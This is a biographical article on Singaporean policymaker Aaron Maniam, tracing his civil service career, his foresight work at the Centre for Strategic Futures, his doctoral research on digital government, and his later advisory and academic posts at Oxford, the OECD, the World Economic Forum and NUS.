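# Aaron Maniam: career from the Singapore civil service to Oxford's Blavatnik School and the National University of Singapore

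## Education, diplomacy and long-range planning, 1998–2013

Aaron Maniam is a Singaporean policymaker and academic who works on how governments use and regulate digital technology, including artificial intelligence, and how they plan for the long term. At the National University of Singapore, he is Deputy Director of the Institute of Policy Studies, a policy think tank, and Professor in Practice at the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy. He moved there in 2026 from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. Earlier, he worked in the Singapore government, where his last post was Deputy Secretary, a senior civil service post below a ministry's Permanent Secretary.

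### Scholarships and the Administrative Service

Singapore selects many of its future senior officials before they start university. The Public Service Commission, a constitutional body that oversees senior appointments and discipline in the civil service, pays for a student's degree in return for a period of government service, known as a bond. Under the current terms, set out in the commission's *PSC Scholarship*, the money covers tuition, living allowances and, for those who study abroad, a return air fare. The bond is six years after a degree in an English-speaking country, five after one elsewhere abroad and four after one in Singapore. The commission's *Annual Report 2025* records 61 awards that year, with 53 of the recipients going overseas, 28 of them to Britain.

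Some recipients train for a particular profession, such as medicine, teaching or diplomacy, and others for the armed forces or police. The government can post those on the public administration track wherever it needs them. These generalists aim to join the Administrative Service, a small corps that holds most senior policy posts in the ministries. The Commission approves every appointment to the Service, and in 2025 it found 17 candidates suitable.

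A scholarship does not bring automatic entry to the Administrative Service. The government has appointed no fresh graduates directly to it since 2003, according to a written parliamentary reply by Chan Chun Sing, the minister in charge of the public service (Chan (2023), *Profile of Administrative Officers in the Public Service*). Officers generally work elsewhere for at least a few years first. Most are still scholars, though the share who had not held a government scholarship rose from around 7% to about 11% in the decade to the end of 2022.

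Maniam belonged to this corps. He writes in his National University of Singapore staff profile, *Aaron Shahril Yusoff Maniam*, that he served in both the Foreign Service and the Administrative Service between 2004 and 2023, but he gives no date for the move from one to the other. Since he joined after the 2003 change, he would ordinarily have had to prove himself in other work first. Returning scholars used to spend four years in a Management Associate Programme before the Administrative Service considered them, according to the *ACCSM+3 International Symposium*, a volume on civil services in Southeast Asia. Maniam's first four years in government, all at the Foreign Ministry, would fit that pattern, but this is a guess from the dates.

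### Oxford, Yale and Washington

The fullest account of his early career is *Aaron Maniam*, a biography from the School of International Futures (SOIF), a foresight organisation. He won the Commission's Overseas Merit Scholarship in 1998 and went to Somerville College, Oxford, to read philosophy, politics and economics. He was president of the Oxford Economics Society in 2000, held the Mary Somerville prize for academic excellence, and graduated in 2001 with double First Class Honours. He then spent a year at Yale and took a master's degree in international and development economics in 2002. Neither SOIF's biography nor the university's profile lists a post for the year and a half between Yale and January 2004, when he joined the Foreign Service.

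His first job there was on the North America desk in Singapore. The Civil Service College's *Aaron Maniam* records that he moved to the embassy in Washington in 2006 as First Secretary. He stayed until early 2008 and was the embassy's principal coordinator for liaison with Congress and for Middle East issues. None of the biographies names a bill or a negotiation that he worked on. In the Public Service Division's *We're Learning How to Roll with the Punches and Be More Agile* (2021), an interview from his time as Deputy Secretary, he said the Foreign Ministry taught him how complex and interdependent government work is and how much international networks matter.

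### The Centre for Strategic Futures

In 2008 Maniam became a deputy director in the Strategic Policy Office, part of the Public Service Division of the Prime Minister's Office. He worked there on long-term trends and scenario planning, in which officials write a few contrasting accounts of the future and check their plans against each. Scenario planning is part of strategic foresight, the study of possible futures to test and prepare policy rather than to make predictions.

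Singapore had been using scenario planning for about twenty years by then. In the 1980s Peter Ho, a Deputy Secretary at the Ministry of Defence and later Head of the Civil Service, suggested borrowing the method from the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. The work moved to the Prime Minister's Office in 1995, and the first national scenarios came out two years later. One of them, "Hotel Singapore", described a rich, cosmopolitan city whose citizens felt little attachment to it. In another, "A Home Divided", people identified strongly with their own communities but weakly with the nation. Ministries then had to review their strategies against the scenarios.

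The Centre's staff wrote in *Conversations for the Future* (2011), the Public Service Division's history of Singapore's planning, that scenario teams tended to extend present trends in a straight line, which left little room for sudden shocks. They added that a national exercise took about two years, with few chances to correct it on the way. The Asian financial crisis of 1997, the arrests of Jemaah Islamiah militants in 2002 and the SARS epidemic of 2003 had all come as surprises. In 2004 the government added the Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme, which gave analysts software for finding weak signals of possible shocks, and a framework that ranked strategic risks across all ministries. Officials set up the Centre for Strategic Futures to bring the scenarios, the scanning and the risk work together.

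Ho also wanted it to counter officials' psychological biases. In *Thinking About the Future*, an extract from a 2009 speech published in 2010 in the Civil Service College's journal, ETHOS, he argued that officials discount distant risks too heavily and notice mainly the evidence that fits what they already believe. Planners also have an incentive to tone down their scenarios, since presenting a radically different future may make them look out of touch, and milder scenarios give their superiors less reason to prepare. Ho proposed a small group with no day-to-day duties, whose job would include challenging conformist thinking, finding emerging risks and training other officials to ask "what if" questions.

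That solves part of the problem. Staff with protected jobs can write bolder scenarios, but ministries have no more reason than before to spend money on them. The Centre's own people seem to have known this. In their 2011 history, they used a phrase from Shell's scenario team to describe the Centre as "tolerated but not embraced" by the rest of government, which they considered a necessary balance. In 2015 the government tied the Centre more closely to decisions by moving it to the Strategy Group in the Prime Minister's Office, where its work feeds into the planning cycle for the whole government.

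Accounts of when the Centre for Strategic Futures began seem inconsistent, mostly because they confuse the organisation with the post of Head. According to the Public Service Division, officials developed the idea of a "Centre for Strategic Anticipation" inside the National Security Coordination Centre in December 2008 and established it under its present name in early 2009. The then Prime Minister, Lee Hsien Loong, also gave 2009 in his foreword to the 2019 tenth-anniversary issue of the Centre's *Foresight*. Maniam became the first Head in January 2010, while keeping his work at the Strategic Policy Office. The university's profile combines the two jobs in one entry that starts in January 2008, before the Centre existed. A 2026 conference biography, FWD50's *Aaron Maniam*, credits him with "starting" the Centre. He may well have helped to build it during 2009, since it sat inside his own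 office, but the plan came from above him, so "first Head" is the safer description.

### How the methods work

The Centre kept scenario planning and added other techniques, calling the combination "Scenario Planning Plus". The Centre for Strategic Futures' *Our Approach* groups the tools under six purposes: defining the problem, scanning the environment, making sense of the findings, developing possible futures, designing strategies and monitoring. To define a problem, staff use complexity theorist Dave Snowden's Cynefin framework, which sorts problems by how clear the link is between cause and effect. Officials can analyse and plan when the link is clear, but when it becomes visible only afterwards, the advice is to try something small, watch what happens and respond.

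The Emerging Strategic Issues exercise, a search for problems that are not yet critical but could do serious harm, departs furthest from the old scenarios. In 2011 it ran roughly as follows. Staff collected a deliberately varied list of issues from research, interviews and online conversations, including with people outside government and outside Singapore. After staff filtered the list, a group of senior public-sector leaders voted, ranking each issue on its impact on Singapore, its likelihood, and how far it would catch agencies off guard despite existing safeguards. The shortlist became the Centre's research agenda, which then included cyber-terrorism, human augmentation and an energy crisis. Where an issue clearly belonged to one or more agencies, the Centre worked with them directly or set up a joint team. Staff kept tracking the issues so they could raise them again with policymakers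 at a useful moment.

The vote is the questionable step, because leaders who mark an issue down as unlikely may discard the kind of shock the Centre was meant to catch. The third criterion works against this by favouring issues that nobody is ready for. Staff also kept watching the issues that lost the vote, in case the voters shared a blind spot.

The first exercise took place in 2009 with the Global Business Network, a scenario consultancy. The first two exercises each lasted about a year, and the Centre moved to a quarterly schedule from the third, according to *The 30-Year History of Singapore's Foresight Planning* by RSPRC, a research centre at National Taiwan University. By 2019 staff were also asking agencies how ready they were for each issue, and dropping issues that an agency was already handling. The best evidence that any of this work changed policy comes from the Centre for Strategic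 Futures' *Foresight for Governance in Singapore* (2019), a set of slides that carries Maniam's contact address, although he had left the Centre eight years before. The slides describe two modest and believable results. A paper on genetic tests sold directly to consumers prompted the Health Ministry to look at strengthening a moratorium on insurers' use of genetic information. Another, on "faker news", led the Law Ministry to make sure that legislation on misinformation would allow for advances in video and audio editing. The slides also list measuring value among the unsolved problems of foresight.

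Backcasting, a reversed form of scenario planning, dates more clearly from Maniam's own time as Head. Participants describe the future they most want or most fear, then work backwards to the present to find a path that could lead there. In May 2010 strategists from the Centre and the Strategic Policy Office tried it with a group of senior decision-makers. The Public Service Division reported that the exercise was not always comfortable, but that several participants found it worthwhile because it raised social and moral questions that policymakers had tended to neglect. The Ministry of National Development used the technique at its retreat that October, and the information ministry followed in August 2011.

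The OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation attributed much of the Centre's influence to its central position in government, which gives it access to senior leaders and standing with other agencies. It also praised the practice of lending the Centre officials who then carry its habits to their next posts. Summing up what he had learned, Maniam said in the 2021 interview that everyone in a discussion brings a view of the world that is "somewhat correct, but also incomplete".

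### The Civil Service College and its games

In July 2011 Maniam moved to the Civil Service College, the government's training body, as director of one of its institutes. SOIF's biography calls it the Institute of Policy Development, while the College and the National University of Singapore call it the Institute of Public Sector Leadership. The names differ because the College later renamed it, as the Internet Governance Forum's *Aaron Maniam*, an official biography from 2022, shows. The institute ran leadership programmes for the top 1% of the public-sector workforce. Maniam also led work on a curriculum in complexity science, the study of systems whose many interacting parts produce results that no one can predict by studying the parts alone.

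In 2012 Maniam started the College's Applied Simulation Training laboratory, or CAST, to try out what SOIF's biography calls "serious play". Ho had already pressed for such games as Head of the Civil Service, and in 2010 the Centre, under Maniam, had built one with the Ministry of Manpower about labour relations and developing workers' skills.

The case for games rests on a distinction between knowledge that people can write down and knowledge that they get only by doing. *Simulations, Exercises and Games in the Civil Service* (ETHOS, 2016) takes its main example from the psychologist Gary Klein's study of firefighters. Klein found that they act on the first remembered pattern that resembles the fire in front of them, rather than working through a decision tree, so a larger stock of patterns makes for better decisions. Similarly, the American air force found that a pilot's chances of survival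 rose sharply after ten combat missions, and in 1975 it created an exercise to simulate those ten. A policy game is meant to give officials the same kind of experience cheaply and without real casualties.

One of the College's games, "Villa La Rose", is loosely based on a real case in which the authorities decided to build an underground railway station at the entrance to the Maplewoods condominium. In the game, players argue over a drilling shaft outside a fictional block of flats. Each plays someone with a stake in the dispute and their own motives, and has to deal with the others. Players see how people with different interests reach decisions, what assumptions they themselves brought to the game, and what public consultation can and cannot do. By early 2016 the College had run it more than thirty times.

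That number is some evidence of demand, but it doesn't show whether the players went on to make better policy. The comparison with firefighters is also a little generous. A firefighter finds out within minutes whether a choice was right, while an official may wait years, and in a game the only feedback comes from the other people in the room. ETHOS acknowledges a related weakness, which is that most players are civil servants and may just confirm one another's expectations of how a resident or a shopkeeper would react. Its remedy is to bring in outsiders for some games.

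### Honours and outside work

Most of Maniam's honours date from these years, and most reward promise. The Asia Society, an American organisation that promotes ties with Asia, named him an Asia 21 Young Leader, according to OECD OPSI's short biography *Aaron Maniam*, which gives no year. The World Economic Forum made him a Young Global Leader in January 2013, according to SOIF. Both are networks of rising leaders more than prizes for a particular achievement. In January 2011 the Orchid Jayceettes, a Singapore civic group, chose him as one of eight Outstanding Young Singaporeans. The Singapore Youth Award, which the Prime Minister presented to him in June 2012, carries more official weight. It is the country's highest honour for young people and recognises both professional work and community service. He is also a Fellow of the Royal Society of Arts, a London society that promotes social and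 practical improvement, but OECD OPSI gives neither a date nor a reason for the fellowship.

Outside government, Maniam has published two collections of poetry and trained to facilitate dialogue between religious and ethnic groups, according to the International Development Law Organization's *Speaker Bio*.

In May 2013 he won a Lee Kuan Yew Scholarship, this time without a bond, and that summer he left the College to study public policy at Oxford.

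## Industry policy, a doctorate and the communications ministry, 2013–2023

Maniam spent a year from September 2013 at the Blavatnik School of Government, Oxford's school of public policy, and earned a Master of Public Policy with distinction. He had worked in government for nearly ten years by then, but this was his first degree in public policy. The Singapore government paid for it through the award he had won in May 2013, listed in full in his Internet Governance Forum biography as the Lee Kuan Yew Postgraduate Scholarship.

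### The trade ministry

In September 2014 he moved to the Ministry of Trade and Industry, where he worked on industry policy for three years. The Civil Service College lists his title as Director (Industry), and his National University of Singapore profile lists it as Senior Director. The dates match, so these are almost certainly the same job.

According to his Internet Governance Forum biography, Maniam coordinated economic policies, regulated the manufacturing, services and tourism sectors, and oversaw long-term economic transformation. Manufacturing and services make up most of Singapore's economy, so the description is too broad to show what he did from week to week.

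He was more specific in his September 2021 interview with the Public Service Division, although the projects he named were all in tourism. They included the Singapore Grand Prix, the city's Formula One race, and an update to the Integrated Resorts, two casino complexes, after ten years of operation. The resorts opened in 2010 and he left the ministry in 2017, so he can only have worked on the early stages of the update. He also worked on the development of Mandai, the district around Singapore's zoo, first with the state investment company Temasek Holdings and later with Mandai Safari Park Holdings.

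In all of these, the government needed companies to build or run something it wanted. Maniam said the job taught him to manage stakeholders, and that government should act as a steward and convener instead of doing everything itself. He later said much the same about technology.

Long-term economic planning would have suited Maniam, a former head of the Centre for Strategic Futures, but the official biographies credit him only with general oversight of it and mention no particular plan or target that he produced.

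### Dating the doctorate

Maniam began a doctorate at the Blavatnik School in October 2017, the month after he left the trade ministry, and finished in June 2022. Those dates come from his National University of Singapore profile. Other biographies are vague or misleading. The World Economic Forum lists both the doctorate and his master's degree beside the year 2014, as if he had completed them before he joined the trade ministry. But the accounting firm EY described him as a doctoral candidate when he was already Deputy Secretary, which fits the later dates.

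He therefore had a little over two years for research before he became Deputy Secretary in January 2020, and took almost two and a half more to finish the doctorate while in the post. His profile lists no government job for the first period, but he counts his service as running from 2004 to 2023, so he was probably on study leave. The University of Oxford's *Dr Aaron Maniam* records that he held a Clarendon Scholarship, Oxford's own award for graduate students, so this time his main scholarship did not come from the Singapore government.

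He also presented three documentaries for the Singapore broadcaster Channel News Asia, according to his Internet Governance Forum biography: two about work, in 2018 and 2019, and *Chasing Scarcity* in 2020. His chapter "Digitalisation and Public Policy: Conceptualising a New Space" appeared in Feldner's *Redesigning Organizations* (2019), a collection on how organisations should adapt to a connected society. The electronic edition came out in December 2019, a month before he started at the communications ministry. The chapter is close in subject to his doctorate but may have been separate work.

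### Three digital states

Maniam's doctorate was broadly about how governments and societies can best use digital technology, according to his IDLO biography. To study this, he compared the digitalisation of tax and social policy agencies in Estonia, New Zealand and Singapore, according to his biography from Para Limes, where he sits on the governing board.

The choice of agencies makes sense because tax offices collect money from much of the population and social policy agencies pay money out. Both handle many personal records, and both cause hardship when their systems fail. Comparing agencies that do similar work in different countries also makes it easier to see the effect of each country's way of governing.

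Because all three countries are small states with a reputation for digital government, comparing them cannot show what separates leaders from countries that lag behind. Maniam could still compare projects that went well with projects that went badly, and his main finding is based on that comparison.

Maniam was still working on his doctorate when he gave the interview published as the Public Service Division's *Everything We Do is Designing an Experience of Some Kind* (2021). He said he had found that projects did better when the officials who dealt with technology suppliers knew enough about the technology themselves. He gave a longer account in Governance Matters' *In-skilling Our Way to a Digital Government*, an interview that the Blavatnik School dates to 2022.

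Before a contract is signed, officials who don't understand the technology may not know what they are asking for, and suppliers are strongly tempted to take advantage. Once the work begins, the officials struggle to check what the supplier is doing. Maniam gave two examples of governments that had left too much to their suppliers: the Estonian agency that makes social payments, and the digitalisation of New Zealand's education payroll. The second was presumably Novopay, which went live in 2012 and paid many school staff incorrectly. It belonged to neither a tax nor a social policy agency, so he seems to have used evidence from outside his main cases.

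The governments he studied had all concentrated on three kinds of skill:

- Technical staff, such as programmers and engineers, who can work on the system itself.
- Digital leaders, who may not know the technology in depth but can connect what it does now with what it may do later.
- Contract managers who understand technology. A contract for a table or a laptop can specify exactly what the buyer wants, but a digital project changes as it goes along, and the person managing the contract has to cope with that.

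They acquired those skills in different ways. Singapore used public-sector scholarships, on-the-job training and leadership programmes, including the Administrative Service, and spread technical knowledge across many areas of government. New Zealand had been early to adopt New Public Management, a movement that brought private-sector methods into government, and it made long-term hires from private firms. It was also changing its laws to encourage agencies to build their own capabilities. Estonia already had many engineers, partly because of Soviet space and scientific research, and could move them to digital work.

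Maniam concluded that a government should start from its own administrative system, since a method that works in Singapore may fail in a New Zealand department. This limits how far his results apply elsewhere. The comparison shows that a country needs skilled officials, but not how to get them without Estonia's engineers or Singapore's scholarships.

### In-skilling

Maniam thought governments were too quick to give up on technology because they could not match the expertise of a Google or a Facebook. His remedy was "in-skilling", a word he coined as a contrast to outsourcing. It means building up a skill inside government, as governments already do when they train their own teachers, doctors and nurses.

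In-skilling begins with counting the skills a government already has. Scientific agencies and the armed forces may employ people whose knowledge would transfer to digital work. The government can then fill the gaps. Before deciding whether to outsource a new project, officials should ask whether it is critical to their mission, how specific it is to their agency, and how they will measure success.

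Maniam did not want governments to build everything themselves. He saw little reason for an agency to develop its own chatbot, for example, since the skills involved are not specific to government. He told the Public Service Division that governments need their own coders and engineers, but that simply hiring more of them would bloat the workforce. He told Governance Matters that a specialist team of five or ten people might be enough. Most other officials would need only to become better-informed buyers.

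Maniam advised poorer countries to treat outsourcing as training. He said a government that hires a supplier should put its own people on the project, so that they can do more of the work next time. He had applied a similar rule when building up foresight work in Singapore. Any agency that wanted his help with a project had to supply two staff for every one of his. Otherwise, he said, the agencies would have relied on his team forever.

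The central finding is plausible, but the two interviews do not establish it. Maniam did not explain in either how many projects he had compared or how he had judged success. An agency whose officials understand technology may also have better managers, who could be the reason its projects go well. He was also assessing his own employer. Both failures he named were abroad, while he said that Singapore had done a good job. The thesis itself may be much more critical of Singapore.

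### Deputy Secretary

Maniam became a Deputy Secretary at the Ministry of Communications and Information in January 2020. He oversaw its work on the digital economy, digital literacy and inclusion, and digital diplomacy, according to the University of Oxford. An OECD OPSI biography also lists digital regulation and public sector broadcasting. It gives his title as Deputy Secretary (Industry and Information), while most other sources give "Industry and International", so his responsibilities may have changed while he was there. None of these descriptions mentions artificial intelligence, which he is now better known for.

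The COVID-19 pandemic shaped the job almost from the start. The ministry's communications teams had to arrange press conferences at very short notice, and other staff had to set up digital access programmes just as quickly. In the 2021 interview with the Public Service Division, Maniam described his team's priority as "maximising the dividend and minimising the divide" from adopting technology.

SME Go Digital was meant to increase the dividend by giving small and medium-sized firms financial support and access to the capabilities they needed to adopt digital tools. The scheme dates from 2017, so Maniam inherited it. A subsidy helps a firm that knows what it wants but cannot afford it. It helps less when the owner cannot tell which systems are useful, and may even make it easier to buy the wrong one.

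Another programme dealt with that problem by assigning experienced technologists to mentor businesses as they went digital. The mentors had the skills to run a company's technology as its Chief Technology Officer. The scheme resembles the remedy in Maniam's doctorate, since a small firm facing a software supplier is at much the same disadvantage as an agency facing a large contractor. He did not draw the comparison in the interview, and there is no sign that his research inspired the scheme. It also leaves open whether the firm's staff learn enough to manage once the mentor has gone, a question his own two-for-one rule was meant to answer.

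To narrow the divide, the ministry provided computers and internet access to families in need. Maniam's team was also responsible for ensuring that older, disabled and disadvantaged people had the skills to benefit from technology, which was probably harder than providing equipment. Teo (2022), in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Ministry of Communications and Information*, reported surveys in which 76% of Singaporeans said they were comfortable using digital technologies, but only 40% had installed cybersecurity apps on their phones. Among people aged 60 and above, 67% used instant messaging, but only 40% could recognise and avoid phishing, in which fraudsters pose as someone trustworthy to steal information.

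Maniam did not give budgets for these programmes or say how many firms or families they reached. Teo reported that the information and communications sector had grown by an average of 9.4% a year since 2016, and that technology professionals had increased from about 180,000 in 2016 to 216,000 in 2020. Most of this growth came before Maniam arrived, so it does not measure his work.

### The ministry's work and his own

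The clearest case of Maniam influencing a result is a small one, the addition of sign language interpretation to televised broadcasts of major speeches. He had learned more about working with people who have visual or hearing impairments while talking to a friend who campaigns for disabled people, and the ministry was then considering how to make its communications more accessible. He told Public Service Division that the change happened partly because officials had been curious enough to ask people what they needed, but he said "we" and did not claim the decision as his own.

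On regulation, his own contribution is much harder to separate from the ministry's. In the other 2021 interview, he said his team's work covered disinformation, competition, data security and privacy. The ministry pursued a large programme in these areas while he was there. In 2020 the government amended its data protection law to recognise business improvement as a legitimate use of personal data. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for a data breach to S$1 million, or 10% of local annual turnover for organisations with a turnover above S$10 million, whichever was higher. The government delayed the new fines because of the pandemic and set them to start in October 2022.

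Teo also announced binding codes of practice that would require online platforms to limit children's exposure to harmful content, respond promptly when users reported it, and publish information about how much of it they carried. She compared this approach to launching a "minimum viable product", a basic version that technology firms improve after release. Maniam described a similar attitude among the ministry's leaders. When the audio app Clubhouse became popular, Teo's predecessor, S. Iswaran, proposed holding a public dialogue on it within a couple of weeks and adjusting later. Writing a law this way is much riskier than trying out an app, however, because a badly drafted code can bind companies and users until someone amends it.

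Maniam may have advised on some of these measures, but there is no evidence of what he recommended. Ministers answer for policy in Singapore's parliamentary system, and officials' advice usually stays private.

In digital diplomacy, his team shared knowledge with other governments, worked on agreements on data use, and helped update free trade agreements with chapters on digital trade. He told the Public Service Division that the ministry was considering how digitalisation could be "part of our overall foreign policy". He did not name any of the agreements or say whether he had negotiated any himself.

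### Global positioning

By March 2022, Maniam was also Chief of the Global Positioning Strategy Office, which worked across the whole government. According to his Internet Governance Forum biography, he coordinated agencies' efforts in global branding, public diplomacy (communicating with people in other countries as well as with their governments) and soft power (the ability to influence others through attraction instead of force or payment).

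Diplomats, tourism officials and the agencies that court foreign investors each present Singapore to a different audience, and they can easily contradict one another. Maniam had worked on diplomacy in Washington and on tourism at the trade ministry, which made him an obvious choice to coordinate them. His biographies describe this task in general terms and don't mention any campaign he directed or any measure of whether foreign opinion changed.

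He left the communications ministry in mid-2023. The National University of Singapore profile gives May and the Civil Service College gives June.

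## Oxford, international advisory work and the move to NUS, 2023–2026

Maniam, who already had two degrees from the Blavatnik School, returned in 2023 as a member of staff. The School aims to improve government and policymaking worldwide by teaching current and future leaders, doing research and working with governments, according to its job advertisement *Digital Transformation Manager* (2025).

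He was a Fellow of Practice, a title for people whose expertise comes from government or other public work. He was also Director of Digital Transformation Education, a role concerned with teaching people how to redesign an organisation's services, processes and skills around digital technology. Somerville College's *Aaron Maniam* dates both titles to 2023 but gives the second as "Digital Education Transformation", which would be a different job. The National University of Singapore and the British government both use "Digital Transformation Education".

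### Teaching

Maniam taught on the Master of Public Policy, the degree he had taken ten years earlier, and in executive education, which offers short courses to people already in work. His Blavatnik School of Government biography lists these programmes but no individual courses. According to his FWD50 biography, both his teaching and his research at Oxford dealt with digital technology in government and with long-term planning.

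He also convened the School's digital "thematic cluster", a group meant to bring scholars and practitioners together on digital issues. His biographies repeat that description almost word for word and mention no project, event or publication from the cluster, so it may have been more a forum for colleagues than a research team.

His teaching in Singapore is better documented. The National University of Singapore has employed him as an adjunct teacher since August 2010, first in its University Scholars Programme and then in NUS College. His modules have included "Leadership in a Complex World", which fits his work on complexity science at the Civil Service College, and "Polycentric Governance: Possibilities and Pitfalls", on systems in which several centres of authority share decisions. The adjunct appointments continued while he was Deputy Secretary and while he was at Oxford, though he may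 not have taught every year.

Somerville, his old college, made him a Senior Associate. The post has the same standing as a Senior Research Fellowship but is for people whose contributions lie outside traditional academia. Somerville expected him to supervise graduate students interested in public policy and development, advise students who wanted government careers, and contribute to its multi-faith chapel programme. In 2024 the Civil Service College in Singapore, where he had once run an institute, made him a Fellow, according to its biography of him.

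### The World Economic Forum councils

Maniam's advisory posts gave him access to governments but no power over them. The earliest of the main ones began while he was still Deputy Secretary. According to the Centre for Future Generations, he co-chaired the Global Future Council on the Future of Technology Policy from January 2022 to December 2024. The council belonged to a network of expert groups run by the World Economic Forum, the Swiss-based organisation behind the annual Davos meeting. His co-chair was Beena Ammanath, who ran an AI institute at the consultancy Deloitte. The World Economic Forum's *Global Future Council on the Future of Technology Policy* describes the group's task as working out how to change policies, regulations and institutions so that technologies can spread responsibly.

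In October 2024, the council published the World Economic Forum white paper *Technology Policy*. The paper argued that well-designed policy can make technology more responsible and trustworthy. Its guidance for policymakers drew on the Forum's earlier work on digital trust and on agile governance, in which regulators revise rules as a technology changes. It also included a list of actions and case studies from several countries.

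Maniam's published comment on the paper gives little indication of his own views. The version quoted by the Blavatnik School of Government opens with the council's mission statement, almost word for word. A group produced the paper, and the Forum attached its usual warning that the results might not represent its views or those of its members.

He then became co-chair of a second council, on GovTech and Digital Public Infrastructure, for the Forum's 2025–2026 term. GovTech is technology for running government and its services, and digital public infrastructure means shared systems, such as digital identity and data exchange, that many services depend on. The World Economic Forum's *Global Future Council on GovTech and Digital Public Infrastructure* addressed how governments could use these tools in the public interest while limiting unequal access and risks to privacy.

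In May 2026 this council produced the World Economic Forum's *The GovTech Compass* (2026), which asks in its foreword why promising digital reforms so often disappoint in practice, a question close to the one Maniam had studied for his doctorate. The council answered with ten principles for governments that are building AI, digital identity and data-sharing into public services. In *Digital government needs a new compass for the AI era*, Horton (2026) summarised the main warning, that governments in a hurry to modernise may lose public trust and exclude people unless they rethink how they design and govern their systems.

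The principles resemble his doctorate but are not necessarily his, since the council's members worked on the problem together for a year. The authors used generative AI for some of the drafting or analysis, then checked the results themselves. Seven months is too short a time to tell whether the principles will change what any government does.

### The British digital centre

On 1 October 2024 the British government named Maniam to a 12-person panel advising on its new "digital centre of government". The government had recently moved three units from the Cabinet Office and the Prime Minister's office into the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology: the Government Digital Service, the Central Digital and Data Office and the Incubator for AI. Tennison (2024), who also sat on the panel, listed the units in *Digital Centre of Government* and called the result "smooched together".

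The units ran GOV.UK, the main website for public services, led a network of more than 28,000 technology professionals across the public sector, and built AI tools for officials. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2024), in *Tech experts to shape government digital vision to drive innovation*, said the panel would help write a ten-year vision for the combined centre, aimed at cutting backlogs and making services easier to use. The panel's other members included a co-founder of the cybersecurity company Darktrace, academics and digital inclusion campaigners.

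According to the Blavatnik School of Government, the panel's members would advise on good practice in industry and abroad, encourage ambitious long-term thinking, and act as a sounding board for proposals. Feryal Clark, the minister for AI and digital government, gave a similar account in March 2025 in reply to a parliamentary question, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025). She said the department had chosen people with a range of experience, including "international voices". Maniam, a former senior official from Singapore, was an obvious candidate to be one of them.

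On joining, he said that digital technology could "truly transform citizen lives" but also brought risks. He said that getting the balance right was a challenge for every government and required "constant learning from global examples of excellence". He called the creation of the panel a major step forward. Statements like this are mostly courtesy, and this one contains no recommendation. His emphasis on foreign examples should be read with some care, because his doctoral research had made him wary of copying methods between countries.

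By that December, the panel was considering what the ten-year vision might contain, according to *Ambitious and future-thinking* (Lane Fox, 2024). Martha Lane Fox, an entrepreneur and member of the House of Lords, co-chaired the panel with Paul Willmott of the Central Digital and Data Office. She had helped to create the Government Digital Service and GOV.UK, and had left government about ten years earlier. She argued that to plan another ten years ahead, the panel had to consider how technology might change what the public expects. Maniam had done this kind of work at the Centre for Strategic Futures. But because the panel advised on the department's own plans, it is hard to separate the effect of its advice from the work of officials, and harder still to identify Maniam's share.

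### The OECD groups

Maniam was already a member of the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures when he joined the British panel. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation made up mostly of rich democracies, compares policies and recommends standards. The expert group considers how AI may develop and what governments should prepare for. OECD.AI's *Aaron Maniam* lists him as an academic member, although he had spent far longer in government than in universities. The Centre for Future Generations seems to describe him as a co-chair, but its wording is garbled and the other biographies call him a member. None of these biographies links him to a particular paper from the group.

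He does co-chair a second OECD group, on strategic foresight. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's Secretary-General, announced it on 6 February 2025 at a conference on safe and ethical AI. Maniam is the external co-chair, and Rafał Kierzenkowski, who heads the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit, is the internal one. The group also has ten members, from countries including Denmark, South Africa, Brazil and New Zealand. One of them, Cheryl Chung, is also from Singapore.

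The OECD's *Expert Group on Strategic Foresight* tasks the group with reflecting on new foresight topics and methods and on how the organisation should apply them. The McGuinness Institute, a New Zealand think tank whose founder belongs to the group, describes the group's support for Kierzenkowski's unit and the Government Foresight Community as informal. The community is a network of officials who work on foresight in their own countries. It meets in person each October and holds online events during the rest of the year.

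By January 2026 the unit had three priorities: strengthening foresight inside the OECD, helping governments build their own, and applying foresight to the organisation's policy work. Kierzenkowski (2026) set these out for a European Union advisory committee in *Strategic Foresight in Geopolitics*. Maniam had helped others build foresight in Singapore, where he had applied his two-for-one rule on staff.

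In May 2025 the OECD published guidelines to help public bodies use foresight in planning and policy. Its research had found that few governments used foresight systematically and that most did not connect it well enough to policy. Finland was one of the few that had begun to tie it firmly to planning. The Centre for Strategic Futures had also struggled to connect foresight to policy when Maniam ran it. The guidelines came out three months after Cormann announced the expert group, but the McGuinness Institute, which reported both events, did not credit the group with them. The lack of a signed report does not show that the members did nothing, because informal advice tends to leave few documents.

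### Brussels and the private sector

Maniam is Senior Fellow for Advanced AI at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. He had joined by March 2025, according to a biography of that date by Salzburg Global, which runs international seminars. He advises the Centre's advanced AI programme on how governments adopt, regulate and oversee new technologies, and its foresight programme on how they organise themselves to prepare for long-term change. The Centre describes him as an adviser to its staff and does not name any report he has written for it.

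He has also sat on the advisory board of Access Partnership, a technology policy consultancy. Its undated biography of him describes his first World Economic Forum council as current and mentions his Oxford teaching, so he had probably joined the board by the end of 2024.

### The move to Singapore

Maniam left his Oxford posts in 2026 for the National University of Singapore, where he became Deputy Director of the Institute of Policy Studies and a Professor in Practice at the Lee Kuan Yew School. His university profile still listed both posts in late November that year. He also became Associate Faculty at the Blavatnik School, a position the school created for former full-time staff who remain involved in its work.

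His university profile has no start date for the new posts, but he probably took them up in the spring. In March 2026 the institute's leadership directory on the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy website listed Janadas Devan as director and Christopher Gee as a deputy director, but not Maniam. By June his profile had both new titles, though at the start of that month he was still missing from the Professors in Practice in the school's *World-Class Faculty and Professors*. Staff directories are often updated late, so neither omission proves that he had not yet started.

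The University of Oxford's website still listed Maniam's old post in July 2026, after his move to NUS, as did the Civil Service College's in September and the Blavatnik School's in October.

At NUS, Maniam works on largely the same subjects as before, though he now singles out generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. He combines applied research, teaching and engagement with policymakers. The profile does not specify which of the institute's programmes he oversees as Deputy Director, or how he divides his time between the institute and the School.

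### The Institute of Policy Studies

Those two employers had only just separated. The institute began in 1988 as an independent think tank and joined the university in 2008 as a research centre of the Lee Kuan Yew School. On 1 April 2026 it left the School and became a university-level research institute with its own board of governors. The Institute of Policy Studies (2026) said it had grown in scale and capabilities, and that the new arrangement would better suit the range of people and organisations it deals with. Devan said the change would let it work with more of the university. The institute kept its staff, programmes and partnerships.

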